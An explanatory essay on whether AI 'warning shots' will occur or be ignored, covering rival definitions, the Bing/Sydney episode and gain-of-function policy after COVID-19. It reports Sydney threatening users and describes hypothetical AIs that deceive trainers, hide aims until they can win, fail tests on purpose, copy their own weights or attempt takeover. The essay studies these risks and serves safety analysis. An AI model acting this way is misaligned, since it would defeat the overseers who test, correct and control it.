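# From "no warning shots" to "warning shots will be ignored": how an AI risk argument changed, and whether it can be tested

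## What counts as a warning shot

Some people who expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe have argued that humanity will get no clear warning before it is too late to stop the technology. Some of the same people also argue that warnings will come, but that companies and governments will not do enough about them in time.

The catastrophe at issue is human extinction, or a permanent loss of human control, caused by AI systems far more capable than people. Writers in the field call this existential risk. The cause that worries them most is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. A misaligned chatbot can do only limited damage, because it produces text and a person decides what to do with it. An agent, by contrast, is an AI model that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. It can run code or log in to other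 people's computers without waiting for a person to decide.

A warning shot is an event short of catastrophe that shows a catastrophic AI risk to people who doubted it. The term comes from the military, where soldiers fire a shot meant to miss so that the other side will turn back. According to *What is a "warning shot"?*, an explainer from the volunteer project AISafety.info, the researcher Paul Christiano brought the term into the AI safety literature in 2019. Writers have never agreed on how much harm the event must do, or on whether it counts if it changes nobody's mind.

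### Rival definitions

The most demanding version came from Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who later worked at OpenAI. In *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios* (2020), Kokotajlo defined a warning shot by its effect on people: it makes a substantial fraction of the relevant actors, such as governments and AI researchers, much more worried about existential risk from AI and more supportive of work against it. A later edit put a number on "substantial". More than half of the relevant people who were sceptical or dismissive at the time had to change their minds. Kokotajlo's example was an AI about as clever as a very clever politician that escapes, tries to take over the world and gets no further than North Korea. (Kokotajlo thought this unlikely, because few systems would be strong enough to frighten people and still too weak to win.)

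One commenter replied that COVID-19 would probably fail the same test for pandemics, and that on this definition there might never again be a warning shot for any existential risk. The commenter wanted a more ordinary standard, which AI systems could meet by embezzling funds or threatening their users. Kokotajlo wrote that the whole disagreement probably came down to the difference between persuading 50% of sceptics and persuading 10%, and conceded that it had been unfair to look only at single events, since a series of minor ones could be just as convincing. That concession is sensible, but it makes the definition harder to apply, because in a long enough series no single incident has to be the warning. Another commenter objected that if only the effect on people matters, a very good book could be a warning shot.

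In 2022, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, defined a warning shot as an event in which people widely perceive AI to have caused a very large amount of destruction. When pressed to be more exact, Bensinger suggested an event about as sudden as the attacks of September 11, 2001 and at least a tenth as shocking, tragic and deadly, which would mean about 300 deaths or more. Bensinger put the chance of one ever happening at 12%, while calling the figure unstable, and guessed that the reaction would be panicky enough to make things worse. An event can meet this definition without changing anyone's mind about existential risk.

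Some definitions require an event to both cause damage and raise concern. The EA Forum's *Warning shot*, a wiki entry from the effective altruism community, defines a warning shot as a global catastrophe that indirectly reduces existential risk by raising concern about future catastrophes. It uses "warning sign" for anything that raises concern, including books and outreach campaigns, but notes that many people use the two terms interchangeably.

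Looser definitions don't require a catastrophe. The forum post *Preparing for a warning shot* requires only a public display of misalignment that does not threaten humanity's existence. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026), which argues for a halt to frontier AI development, lists candidates in an appendix, including a vivid demonstration of AI's help to would-be bioterrorists and an AI caught copying its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) out of its developer's systems. In the discussion under Evan Hubinger's *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* (2020), two researchers disagreed about whether a laboratory result can count. Hubinger, an alignment researcher, thought a warning shot had to involve a deployed model causing obvious harm in the real world, so finding deception in a lab test would not qualify. The other researcher saw no reason to exclude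 lab results.

That second researcher then estimated the probability of each grade of event, assuming that AI progress had no sudden jumps and that nobody had solved the underlying problem by the time AI systems could do that much damage on purpose. The researcher gave 95% to incidents that mainly damage a company's reputation, such as a cleaning robot knowingly sweeping dust under the rug, and 90% to something like embezzlement. An AI that blows up a building and hides the plan from everyone got 60%, and a failed attempt to take over the world got 20%. The same person, with the same view of how AI will develop, could therefore truthfully call warning shots nearly certain or rather unlikely, so a forecast about them is of little use unless it specifies which kind.

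### A chatbot that threatened its users

In early February 2023 Microsoft gave a small group of users a chatbot inside its Bing search engine. Marvin von Hagen, a 23-year-old student in Germany, got it to disclose an internal codename, Sydney, and what looked like its list of rules, and posted them on Twitter. Five days later he asked Bing for its honest opinion of him. According to TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That’s No Laughing Matter* (2023), the reply listed public details about him and called him "a potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality". The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, also quotes Bing as saying "My rules are more important than not harming you". The chatbot told Seth Lazar, a philosophy professor, "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you", and then deleted the message. Microsoft said in a blog post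 that sessions of 15 or more questions could derail Bing, and that users' feedback was helping to make it safer.

| Definition | Does Bing's behaviour count? |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo: more than half of current sceptics change their minds | Almost certainly not. Plenty of people noticed, but nothing like half the sceptics converted. |
| Bensinger: people blame AI for very large destruction | No. Nobody died and nothing broke. |
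| EA Forum: a global catastrophe that lowers existential risk | No. There was no catastrophe to learn from. |
| Hubinger: a deployed model causes obvious real-world harm | Doubtful. Real users had the product, but the harm was a fright. |
| *Preparing for a warning shot*: a public, survivable display of misalignment | Yes, if a chatbot's threats show an aim and not just a bad imitation of one. |
| AISafety.info's broad sense: any AI-caused event that inspires concern | Yes. |

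People can agree on exactly what Bing wrote and still disagree about every row of this table. Connor Leahy told TIME that "Sydney is a warning shot", but as head of the AI safety company Conjecture, he did not need persuading. Von Hagen's remark in the same article is better evidence of the episode's effect on other people, though it is only one student's impression. He said many people had put warnings about AI down to too much science fiction, but more of them were noticing now that the behaviour was in a consumer product.

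### The fire alarm essay

Much of the later argument goes back to *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, published in October 2017. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of human mental work. Yudkowsky was answering researchers who thought it was too early to work on AI safety and who in effect planned to wait for some sign that AGI was close.

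The central image comes from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. They had groups of three students fill in questionnaires in a room, then let in smoke. In Yudkowsky's summary, five of eight groups neither left nor reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, while students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. The usual explanation is that each person tries to look calm while checking how the others are reacting, so everyone sees others who look calm.

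A fire alarm gets people to leave a building even though it is weak evidence of a fire. Yudkowsky could not remember a single alarm that had turned out to be a real fire, and smoke from under a door is a much better sign of one. But once the alarm rings, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for walking out. Katja Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, restated the thesis for AI as the claim that no future development will make it common knowledge that being alarmed about AGI is socially acceptable and not embarrassing.

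Yudkowsky also argued that any sign of approaching AGI would be open to dispute. He pointed to Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, two years before they flew, and to Enrico Fermi, who was 90% confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction and oversaw one three years later. If the people closest to a breakthrough misjudge it this badly, he reasoned, outsiders have little hope of reading the signs. He also described asking a conference panel of eminent AI researchers, who had just agreed that AGI was very far away, to name the least impressive feat they were confident AI could not manage within two years. After a silence, he got two hesitant answers. Even clear progress could be read in more than one way. After a program beat the world's best players at Go, one could say that AI had advanced or that Go had been easier than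 it looked, and both would be partly right. Yudkowsky therefore forecast that people would "not act at all until after it’s essentially over, in the average case", a line that MIRI highlighted in its newsletter that month.

The essay's claim about thresholds has held up well. AISafety.info's *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* points out that chess, Go, the Turing test and making art were each once seen by some people as the sign that AGI was near, and that AI passed all of them without general agreement that it was. The claim about permission looks weaker. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 made the public far more aware of what AI could do, and attention to AI safety then increased markedly. That amounts to at least some permission, and it came earlier than the essay allows for. Grace also doubted the fire alarm analogy, because people often ignore real fire alarms and a group ashamed to look frightened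 can overcome that shame in other ways.

A fire alarm in Yudkowsky's sense also differs somewhat from a warning shot. It signals how capable AI has become and can go off without anything going wrong, whereas a warning shot usually involves an AI that misbehaves or does damage. Both ideas involve a worry about how onlookers will respond. That worry is most of the essay's point, which people miss when they cite the essay as a prediction that no evidence will appear.

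### Is a warning shot a fact about the event?

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern turned that worry into an objection to the whole concept. In *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* (2024), written with Bing in mind, Gwern argued that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". The same incident can look like a warning to one person and a minor, easily patched bug to another. A promise to take AI risk seriously after a warning shot therefore commits a person to nothing, because that person decides what counts as one.

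Gwern thinks warning shots are easy to dismiss by nature, because if something terrible happened, people would call it a disaster instead. On this view, an early attempt at deception or escape will look clumsy, perhaps even sweet, in the way that a small child's death threat is funny. Onlookers can take a near miss as proof that the danger is real or that people exaggerated it, and Gwern notes that people read the nuclear near misses of the Cold War in both ways. Investigators of industrial accidents keep finding that staff saw many small failures, had reasons to ignore them, and mistook the lack of consequences for safety, a pattern called normalisation of deviance. In Sydney's case, Microsoft patched the product, users made songs and memes out of the threats, and by August 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen was posting "FREE SYDNEY".

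This is hard to fault as a description of what happened to Sydney, but it proves less against the concept than Gwern wants. The circularity is a problem only when the person making the promise also judges whether its condition has been met. "More than half of current sceptics will change their minds" is a claim about other people that could be checked with a survey. Bensinger's version does not depend on anyone's views about existential risk, and it includes events that kill hundreds of people, so it is false that everybody uses the term for events in which nothing bad happens. A sceptic can also avoid the circularity by naming the event beforehand, but few do, and on that Gwern has a point.

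The objection does expose a problem with defining a warning shot as something that reduces existential risk, as the EA Forum's entry does. Under that definition, nobody can ignore a warning shot, so the claim that warning shots will be ignored contradicts itself. To ask whether people heed warnings, we have to identify the event separately from the response to it.

### Four steps from event to safety

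A warning that does any good has to pass four steps.

1. The event occurs while people can still stop or redirect AI development.
2. People who doubted the risk recognise the event as evidence of it.
3. Companies and governments act on it in time.
4. What they do is adequate to the risk.

*Warning shots for AI existential risk* divides much the same route into finer steps. Its criteria include that the event be sudden and unexpected, that people attribute it to AI, that they turn against further AI development instead of wanting more of it, and that somebody has a workable policy ready. Recognition depends less on how technically serious an event is than one might expect. In 2015 hackers cut the power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and hardly anyone outside the security world remembers it. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, never reached the pipeline's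 controls, but it led to panic buying, queues for petrol and White House involvement.

A warning that everybody recognises can still come too late. Bensinger allowed that one might come six weeks before the end, when it would make no difference, instead of six years before. Whether the response is adequate is the most contentious step, because the answer depends on how large a person thinks the risk is. Someone who believes, as *Warning shots for AI existential risk* claims, that only an immediate halt to frontier development would be enough must count nearly any ordinary law as a failure, while someone who expects smaller harms may take the same law as a sign that the system works.

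According to the no-warning claim, the first step never happens, because no clear warning shot will come before AI is beyond stopping. Supporters of the unheeded-warning claim grant the warning shot but deny one of the later steps, and they differ on which. Ordinary usage blurs the two claims. Gwern wrote that there will be no "warning shots", but was arguing that such events do occur and that people laugh at them. Yudkowsky's essay is also mostly about whether people recognize a warning. Someone can consistently hold both claims, expecting no warning but also expecting people to fail to use one if it came.

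## The argument that no warning would come

The no-warning claim rests on an argument about what a capable AI would do if it had aims its developers would reject. Nobody set out the whole argument in one place. Its three main premises come from different writers, and each premise met an objection.

1. A capable misaligned AI gains by hiding its aims until it can win. Critics reply that an AI may try to deceive people before it is any good at it, and that people will then catch it.
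2. Few levels of capability lie between an AI too weak to frighten anyone and an AI too strong to fail. Critics reply that frightening people takes far less than nearly conquering the world.
3. Deployed AIs will be copies or close relatives of one another, so they will be aligned or deceptive together, and none will give the rest away. Critics reply that companies will adapt them to very different jobs, and that most kinds of warning don't depend on one AI betraying the others.

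If all three premises hold, the first AI to attack openly will win, so its attack will come too late to serve as a warning.

### The treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the first premise the "treacherous turn", now its usual name, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). An excerpt, *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, describes an AI that cooperates while it is weak, and cooperates better as it gets smarter. Once it is strong enough, it strikes without warning and starts to reshape the world to suit its own values. The AI has a reason to wait, because people who discover its aims early can still switch it off or retrain it. A safe AI and a patient dangerous one may therefore behave the same way in tests.

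Bostrom's scenario does include early accidents, such as a driverless truck crashing into oncoming traffic and a military drone firing at innocent civilians. Investigators blame errors of judgement by the AI in control. Some people call for tighter regulation, others want smarter machines that make fewer mistakes, and a few doomsayers predict much worse. The industry builds the smarter machines, accidents fall, and people conclude that the smarter an AI is, the safer it is. That is true of weak systems but at some point stops being true. By the time researchers have a general AI that passes every test in a sealed environment, anyone who is still worried has to explain away a long record of false alarms, and the industry has invested too much to stop.

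In 2014 Bostrom already expected visible AI failures and thought people would learn the wrong lesson from them. These accidents are poor candidates for warning shots, because a truck's bad judgement reveals nothing about hidden aims. But his scenario, in which the public sees AI fail and responds by building more capable AI, is close to the claim that warning shots will be ignored.

The turn can also happen without a long deception. In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI's final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it gives helpful answers and makes money, because it has no better way to please the sponsor. Then it becomes intelligent enough to see that putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work more reliably. Until then, it has no hidden plan for anyone to discover. In another example, an AI is indifferent to its own survival because it expects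 its programmers to build a successor with similar goals. It malfunctions in an interesting and reassuring way so that the engineers think they have learned something and trust the next system more.

That second example makes the theory hard to test, because both good and bad behaviour could be part of the trick. The legal scholar John Danaher made a related complaint in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), which compares Bostrom's reasoning to that of philosophers who defend belief in God by holding that suffering which looks pointless may serve some good beyond human understanding. Bostrom's critics had proposed testing an AI in a simulated world until its benevolence was beyond reasonable doubt, and Bostrom answered that the AI might only seem benevolent. He also allowed for AIs that fail tests on purpose. Danaher pointed out that, in that case, IBM's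 quiz-playing system Watson might already have been biding its time. He wrote that this could be taken as a sign that the idea is absurd or as a reason to be extremely cautious about all AI.

The charge of absurdity works well against the suggestion that any machine at all might be plotting, but less well against a claim about systems with particular abilities, because researchers can check for those abilities. They can test whether a model recognises that it is being tested, or whether it can keep to a plan over many steps, and there is no reason to think Watson could do either.

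Timing is a bigger problem for the premise. At some point an AI must first work out that deception would help it. In the passages that Danaher quotes, Bostrom accepted that there might be a brief moment before the AI hid this discovery, but thought that it could quickly disguise its planning as an innocuous process. This assumes that the AI is already good at concealment when it first sees a use for it. An AI that tries to deceive people before it can do so well will leave evidence, and if companies deploy many AIs at that stage, there could be a lot of it.

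Ben Goertzel, a researcher on artificial general intelligence, doubted that pretending to have human values would be worth the effort for an AI. In an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Goertzel considered a system that has little spare computing power and that people teach human values as it grows to human-level intelligence. Goertzel argued that acquiring the values would be much easier for such a system than faking them, because lies soon get complicated. The argument depends heavily on the shortage of computing power, and models that reason at length before they answer do not obviously have one.

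The essay also discusses Richard Loosemore's argument that dangerous AI systems would give themselves away early by being useless. Loosemore thought an AI that took "maximize human happiness" to mean putting everyone on a dopamine drip would have botched simpler requests long before, such as stacking blocks or writing a sonnet. But this argument only applies to an AI whose plans go wrong on all kinds of tasks. Bostrom's AI would stack the blocks perfectly, because it does what the sponsor wants for as long as that is the best way to reach its goal.

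In 2022 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, restated the premise in terms of how developers actually train models. *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* imagines a model called Alex that understands its own training and the psychology of the people who run it. Those people make systematic errors of judgement, so in many situations Alex gets a higher score by deceiving them. While they remain in control, its best strategy is to always look safe and to secretly manipulate them when that helps it. On this account, the incentives of ordinary training lead the model to deceive people, which is more believable than a machine suddenly forming a grand plan. Those incentives also give the model reasons for small deceptions long before it could take over, and people ought to notice some of them.

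### The narrow range

Kokotajlo proposed the narrow range in *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios*, published in March 2020, and added that an AI within it would probably realise this and wait. The most likely exception was an AI with little to gain from waiting, which might attempt escape and conquest with only a 1% chance of success and get part of the way. Kokotajlo gave something like this a probability of about 5%.

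Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI later used a similar idea in *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) does not destroy a tenth of the planet, just as primates a tenth of the way to becoming hominids did not travel a tenth of the distance to the moon.

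The premise is plausible if a warning has to be an attempt to seize a country, but much less plausible if something smaller would count. Christiano, the commenter who raised the COVID-19 objection, asked whether Kokotajlo believed the same about humans. Hardly anyone could take over a country, but plenty of people can kill or terrify others. Kokotajlo agreed that if ordinary crimes counted as warnings, the range was not narrow for humans and would not be narrow for AIs either.

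Kokotajlo's remaining claim was a prediction that people would see lesser incidents and stay unconvinced. He thought anything less than an attempt to take over the world would let sceptics say that one bad apple had embezzled some funds and that most AIs behaved exactly as intended. So as early as 2020, the best-known statement of the narrow-range premise depended on something very like the claim that warnings will be ignored.

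Other people who answered the post tried to think of AIs that would be powerful but foolish in some way. One might try to take over the world without understanding that it runs on a particular machine, and destroy the data centre it depends on. Another might break through every barrier to its own reward signal and then do nothing more. An AI that cared only about damaging its own computer case within the next hour might hack a nuclear weapon and aim it at itself, because a more elaborate plan would take too long.

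These examples are odd, but the idea behind them still applies. *Preparing for a warning shot* applies it to present-day systems, which can be highly competent in some domains and very weak in others. Such a model might overestimate its chances or misunderstand an important constraint, and so fail in public. If a takeover requires a dozen skills, an AI with nine of them can do a great deal of damage and still lose. The post also argues that a model has a motive to move early if it expects its developers to change its values before it is strong enough to win.

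### AIs that turn together

Hubinger's 2020 post on homogeneity gave reasons to doubt that one AI would act too soon and alert everybody to the more patient ones. Training an advanced model costs far more than running it, so whoever trains the first one can run many copies. Most other organisations will find it cheaper to buy or license that model than to train a rival. Those that insist on their own, such as a government worried about national security, will copy a method that has already worked, because a failed training run is so expensive. Developers will also use each model to help build the next. Hubinger concluded that the AIs in use at any one time would probably all be aligned to about the same degree, or all misaligned.

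The dangerous case is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training only because doing so serves some other aim. Hubinger thought people would get a warning if a deceptive AI had to act before it was sure of winning, for instance because a competing AI was about to strike first or because the developers were about to replace it with a system that had different aims. If all the AIs want much the same thing, neither is a reason to hurry. They can wait for the best moment and all act at once, and people would have far less chance of recovering from that.

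Hubinger's main critic in the comments agreed that companies would use similar algorithms, but expected them to fine-tune their models (train them further) on very different data for different jobs. The critic thought alignment depended heavily on this step. Hubinger replied that fine-tuning a sufficiently general model mostly determines which task it does and leaves its underlying aims unchanged. The critic also asked why misaligned AIs would all have the same wrong goals. Hubinger answered that copies of a model would automatically share them, and that similar training methods would tend to produce similar mistakes. In 2020, neither had much evidence about the kind of models they were discussing.

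Even if Hubinger is right about shared aims, they would block only some of the routes to a warning. The critic listed five:

- An AI too incompetent for the word "misaligned" to mean much does something bad, and makes it obvious that a stronger one would deceive people.
- A misaligned AI attempts a deception and bungles it.
- A competent misaligned AI, facing replacement, tries a plan that it knows will probably fail.
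- A human researcher demonstrates convincingly that an AI is misaligned.
- Another AI demonstrates it.

The critic thought shared aims affected only the last of these. Hubinger thought they also made bungled and desperate attempts less likely, and did not count the incompetent AI or the human demonstration as warning shots for deception.

The critic's best argument was that humans constantly deceive each other, and often get caught, even though no human can take over the world. If the argument for patience held in general, nobody would lie until they were ready to do so. The critic therefore expected AIs, by default, to provide examples of early deception too, and imagined one that tricks a chief executive into handing over all of a company's money and spends it on something else.

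A third participant replied by comparing an AI takeover to a mutiny. A captain who suspects the crew probably won't see a small mutiny first, because sensible mutineers say nothing until enough of the crew is on their side. The argument doesn't require a sudden jump in ability. If AIs become good at deceiving people and judging their own chances before they are strong enough to take over, the first attempt will be the one that succeeds. The critic conceded this for attempts to take over the world, but thought it had little relevance to predicting the future.

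The third participant conceded more about lesser frauds. An AI that robbed a company would risk being shut down, so it would have some reason to hold back. But it might want the money to set up a copy of itself abroad, or have a short-term goal it could reach before anyone noticed. The participant expected such incidents if AI developed slowly and many groups had AIs of many kinds, but did not think this was the likely scenario. The participant expected any minor warnings to make institutions only moderately more cautious.

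Each analogy seems to fit some cases. A mutiny is a single decisive act, and there is no point in starting one early. An embezzler has thousands of separate opportunities, profits from each one, and usually cannot tell how good the auditors are. AI agents doing ordinary work for many employers are in the embezzler's position, at least until they have a reliable way to plan together.

### Christiano's forecast

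Christiano's reply under *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios* contains the most concrete forecast in these exchanges. Christiano expected plenty of AI systems to fail on a large scale in ways that looked like malice, and then cover it up. AI employees would embezzle funds, AI assistants would threaten and manipulate their users, and AI soldiers would desert. The failure rate would stay low, but a high-profile blow-up would happen every so often. These events would convince most people that the problem was serious, and plenty of people would work on it because they would have to fix it to make AI useful.

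Christiano took Kokotajlo to be imagining a world in which every AI wanted to take over, so that nothing frightening could happen before a failed takeover attempt. Christiano put the chance of such a world at perhaps 10–20%, and Kokotajlo denied assuming it. Christiano thought it much more likely that developers would gradually fix the other failures, until the only ones left came from AIs that were both patient and treacherous. Whether people had received a warning would then depend entirely on how far they were willing to generalise from the failures already fixed.

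This could happen without anyone meaning to hide anything. Suppose testers find a hundred kinds of bad behaviour and the developer trains the model against every one. The training acts only on what the testers can see, so it may not change a model that misbehaves only when it is sure nobody is watching. Recorded incidents fall whether the training has removed the bad behaviour or only limited it to situations the testers don't see. After a few years of such training, a period with few recorded incidents would be weak evidence of safety.

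Christiano's prediction about assistants came true within three years, when Bing's Sydney persona threatened its users. He also expected the AI community to be "radically different" after such events, though he thought it plausible that AI warning shots would work little better than pandemic ones. He could be right about the failures but wrong about the reaction, so the two predictions need separate tests.

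### No warning at all, or none from the last system

The no-warning claim has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, people see no clear sign of misalignment from any AI before it is too late. In the Oxford Martin School's question-and-answer piece *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, Bostrom described such a world as one where "nothing unusual happens until all of a sudden we are all dead". He claimed only that this was far more likely than a film-style battle between a few heroes and a robot army, which does not imply that it was likely.

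In the weak form of the argument, an AI that can kill everyone gives no warning, though weaker systems may fail often and publicly. *Will there be warning shots?* retains this form. Yudkowsky and Soares answer the title's question with "Maybe", and add that "Superintelligences don’t give warning shots". They argue that such an AI would not make clumsy mistakes and let a band of heroes shut it down at the last second. Any disaster that could serve as a warning will almost certainly come from a much dumber AI, and people may then blame the disaster on its dumbness, as they do in Bostrom's story about the truck.

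The weak form is easier to defend, partly because some of it is true by definition. Whenever an AI tries to take over and fails, a defender can say that it was not the kind that matters. But the weak form also assumes that AIs will learn to recognise a hopeless attempt before they are strong enough to make a successful one, and this could be wrong. A highly capable model that understood its situation and still made a clumsy attempt to take power would count against this assumption.

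Someone can also fully accept the weak form of the argument and still expect years of useful warnings from less capable systems. Cotra's 2026 view that the year's warning may be the last is about how many of those warnings remain.

The writers ruled out different things, and some of them were not really in conflict.

| View | What it ruled out or made unlikely | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|
| No-warning claim, strong form | Any clear public sign of misalignment while people can still stop AI | Accidents that look like plain bad engineering |
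| Kokotajlo, 2020 | A failed attempt to take over the world (about 5%) | Crimes and threats that leave most sceptics unmoved |
| Hubinger, 2020 | A deployed model that does obvious harm while hiding its misalignment | Deception in laboratory tests, and harm without deception |
| Christiano, 2020 | Wide use of capable AI without occasional failures that look malicious, or with no change in the AI community after them | A late stage in which only patient, concealed failures remain |
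| Hubinger's critic | Steady progress to very capable AI without lesser deceptions coming to light | No failed takeover before a successful one |
| No-warning claim, weak form | Advance notice from an AI that is able to win | Any number of failures by weaker AIs |

An AI assistant that threatens its users is evidence against the strong form, if the threat is a clear sign of misalignment, but not against Kokotajlo's view or the weak form. A deployed agent that did real harm and concealed it would go against what Hubinger expected. Even a failed takeover attempt would not strictly refute Kokotajlo, who gave it a small chance, though it would be unlikely if the narrow-range premise were true.

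Christiano and the critic of Hubinger would have found their view harder to defend if capable agents had spent years handling money and running computers without one serious deception coming to light. That record would have made the case that AIs were patient much stronger, along with the case that they were well behaved. But neither set a deadline, so both could have kept asking for more time.

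## The argument from COVID-19 and other past disasters

The claim that warning shots will be ignored is about companies and governments, so people can partly check it against disasters unrelated to AI. COVID-19 is the usual example. In October 2022 Nate Soares argued that the pandemic had already shown how governments respond to a warning shot, and that they had failed.

Early in 2021, Soares had urged people in the effective altruism community to do all they could to make governments act sensibly on biological risks, as a practice run for AI. The main test was gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a virus or other agent in ways that can make it more dangerous, often to predict how it might evolve or to design vaccines. Set out as premises, the argument runs like this:

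1. COVID-19 was a warning shot for engineered pandemics. By Soares's count it took tens of millions of lives and cost trillions of dollars.
2. Restricting gain-of-function research was a cheap and obvious response. Governments often pay for the work themselves, and in Soares's telling only about half a dozen researchers were keen on it.
3. Governments did not restrict it, even though people tried hard to persuade them.
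4. Restraining AI is much harder, because far more money depends on it and the danger is more abstract.

Soares concluded that governments would not coordinate on AI after a warning shot either. In his view, anyone who expected them to had to explain why sensible advisers would have much more influence in 2041 than in 2021.

### What COVID-19 was a warning about

People could draw two lessons from the pandemic, that a new virus can kill millions, wherever it comes from, and that a laboratory can start a pandemic. Only the second lesson is a direct reason to restrict gain-of-function research, and it depends on the origin of the virus, which is still disputed. Someone who thinks the virus came from a wild animal can take the pandemic very seriously and still see no new reason to restrict that research. The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), an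 executive order that President Trump signed on May 5 of that year, takes it for granted that COVID-19 "revealed the risk of such practices". The trade publication Fierce Biotech rejected that premise in the title of its report on the order, *Trump's new executive order targets gain-of-function research, citing unsupported 'lab leak' theory*.

Soares also complained that governments had neglected helpful work, such as investing in vaccine infrastructure. This is the stronger half of the argument, and it doesn't depend on where the virus came from. President Biden's Build Back Better plan originally included $30 billion for pandemic preparedness, but the version that became law in 2022, the Inflation Reduction Act, left it out. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) was still urging the president to restore the White House's capacity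 for biodefence.

### Gain-of-function rules, 2014 to 2026

In 2014, years before COVID-19, the Obama administration paused funding for gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. In 2017 the first Trump administration let funding resume, provided that a government panel weighed the risks and benefits of the most dangerous experiments. According to Christian Britschgi's Reason article *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* (2025), the panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them go ahead unchanged. American rules were therefore looser when Soares wrote, nearly three years into the pandemic, than they had been in 2014, so the third premise was true at the time.

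It has become less true since. The Biden administration issued stricter rules in May 2024. *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), a Science article republished by the University of Nebraska Medical Center, reports that COVID-19 helped prompt the rules, though they were narrower than a proposal from the year before. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist and longtime critic of the government's policy, gave them an A minus in a New York Times article by Zimmer and Mueller (2024). The rules never took effect. They were due to start on May 6, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, but Trump's order came a day earlier and gave officials 120 days to revise or replace them.

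The order also called for suspending federally funded work in the meantime. In July 2025 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of biomedical research, announced that it was suspending 40 projects. Even critics of gain-of-function research objected to the list, Britschgi reported, because it included low-risk work on bacteria and fungi and almost nothing on viruses. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist and one of the fiercest critics, accused the officials in charge of virology grants of not reporting their projects. The government did not issue the new policy by the September 2 deadline.

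The policy appeared in July 2026, more than ten months late. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and that aims at, or has a substantial risk of producing, any of seven outcomes. These include making an agent spread more easily, weakening the effect of a vaccine against it, changing which species it infects, and recreating an extinct one. An independent panel must review any project that might come close to falling under the ban. Institutions that break the rules can lose their federal funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH director Jay Bhattacharya called the policy the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research.

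The ban covers only federal money. According to a footnote, stopping all such research by American organisations would take further legislation, and institutions that get no federal funding are only strongly encouraged to adopt similar checks. In most cases scientists may still design new agents on a computer. Research institutions have until January 2027 to set up their review committees, so nobody can yet know how much work will stop. Soares had also asked for coordination between countries, and one country's funding rules fall well short of that.

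In 2022 a commenter asked Soares whether restrictions on the research within the next year would change his estimate of how much a warning shot would help. Restrictions took almost four years, but a government has now imposed them, with real penalties, and cited COVID-19 as a reason. It did so after an election brought in health officials, Bhattacharya and Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who already believed that such research had created the virus. The 2024 rules suggest that some tightening would have come anyway, but the outright ban seems to owe more to who was in office and whom they blamed than to the number of deaths.

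The same history also raises doubts about the second premise. The American Society for Microbiology's *ASM Statement on USG High-Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026) warned that shutting down the categories of research in the new policy would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks. The society represents people whose grants are at stake, but Lipsitch, who wants tighter controls, also had doubts. According to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, he said the policy could turn out anywhere from too permissive to too restrictive. A ban costs the government little money, but somebody has to decide which experiments it covers, and the people who know most about the experiments are the ones who run or fund them. The 40 suspended projects show how badly that decision can go. This obstacle is small compared with the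 commercial interest in AI, so Soares's comparison still holds, although regulating the research was harder than he made it sound.

### Arguing from one case

Even if every premise about COVID-19 were true, the pandemic would be only one case. Laplace's rule of succession, a textbook formula for estimating a rate from very few trials, illustrates how little one case can show. Suppose someone treats every rate at which governments might respond well to warnings, from 0% to 100%, as equally likely. That person should put the chance of a good response at one half, and at one third after a single failure. Soares was much more pessimistic than that, so most of the pessimism must have come from something other than this one case.

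One commenter objected that governments are big and inconsistent, and can fail at an easy task while succeeding at a harder one. The commenter thought this left perhaps a 10% hope of sane behaviour on AI. People in the discussion then suggested past successes, such as the repair of the Y2K computer bug, the bans on biological weapons and on CFCs (chemicals that damage the ozone layer), the destruction of most chemical weapons, and the slow spread of nuclear weapons. One of them reckoned that holding back nuclear weapons was harder than restricting gain-of-function research. If so, a failure to restrict that research is weak evidence about what governments can do elsewhere.

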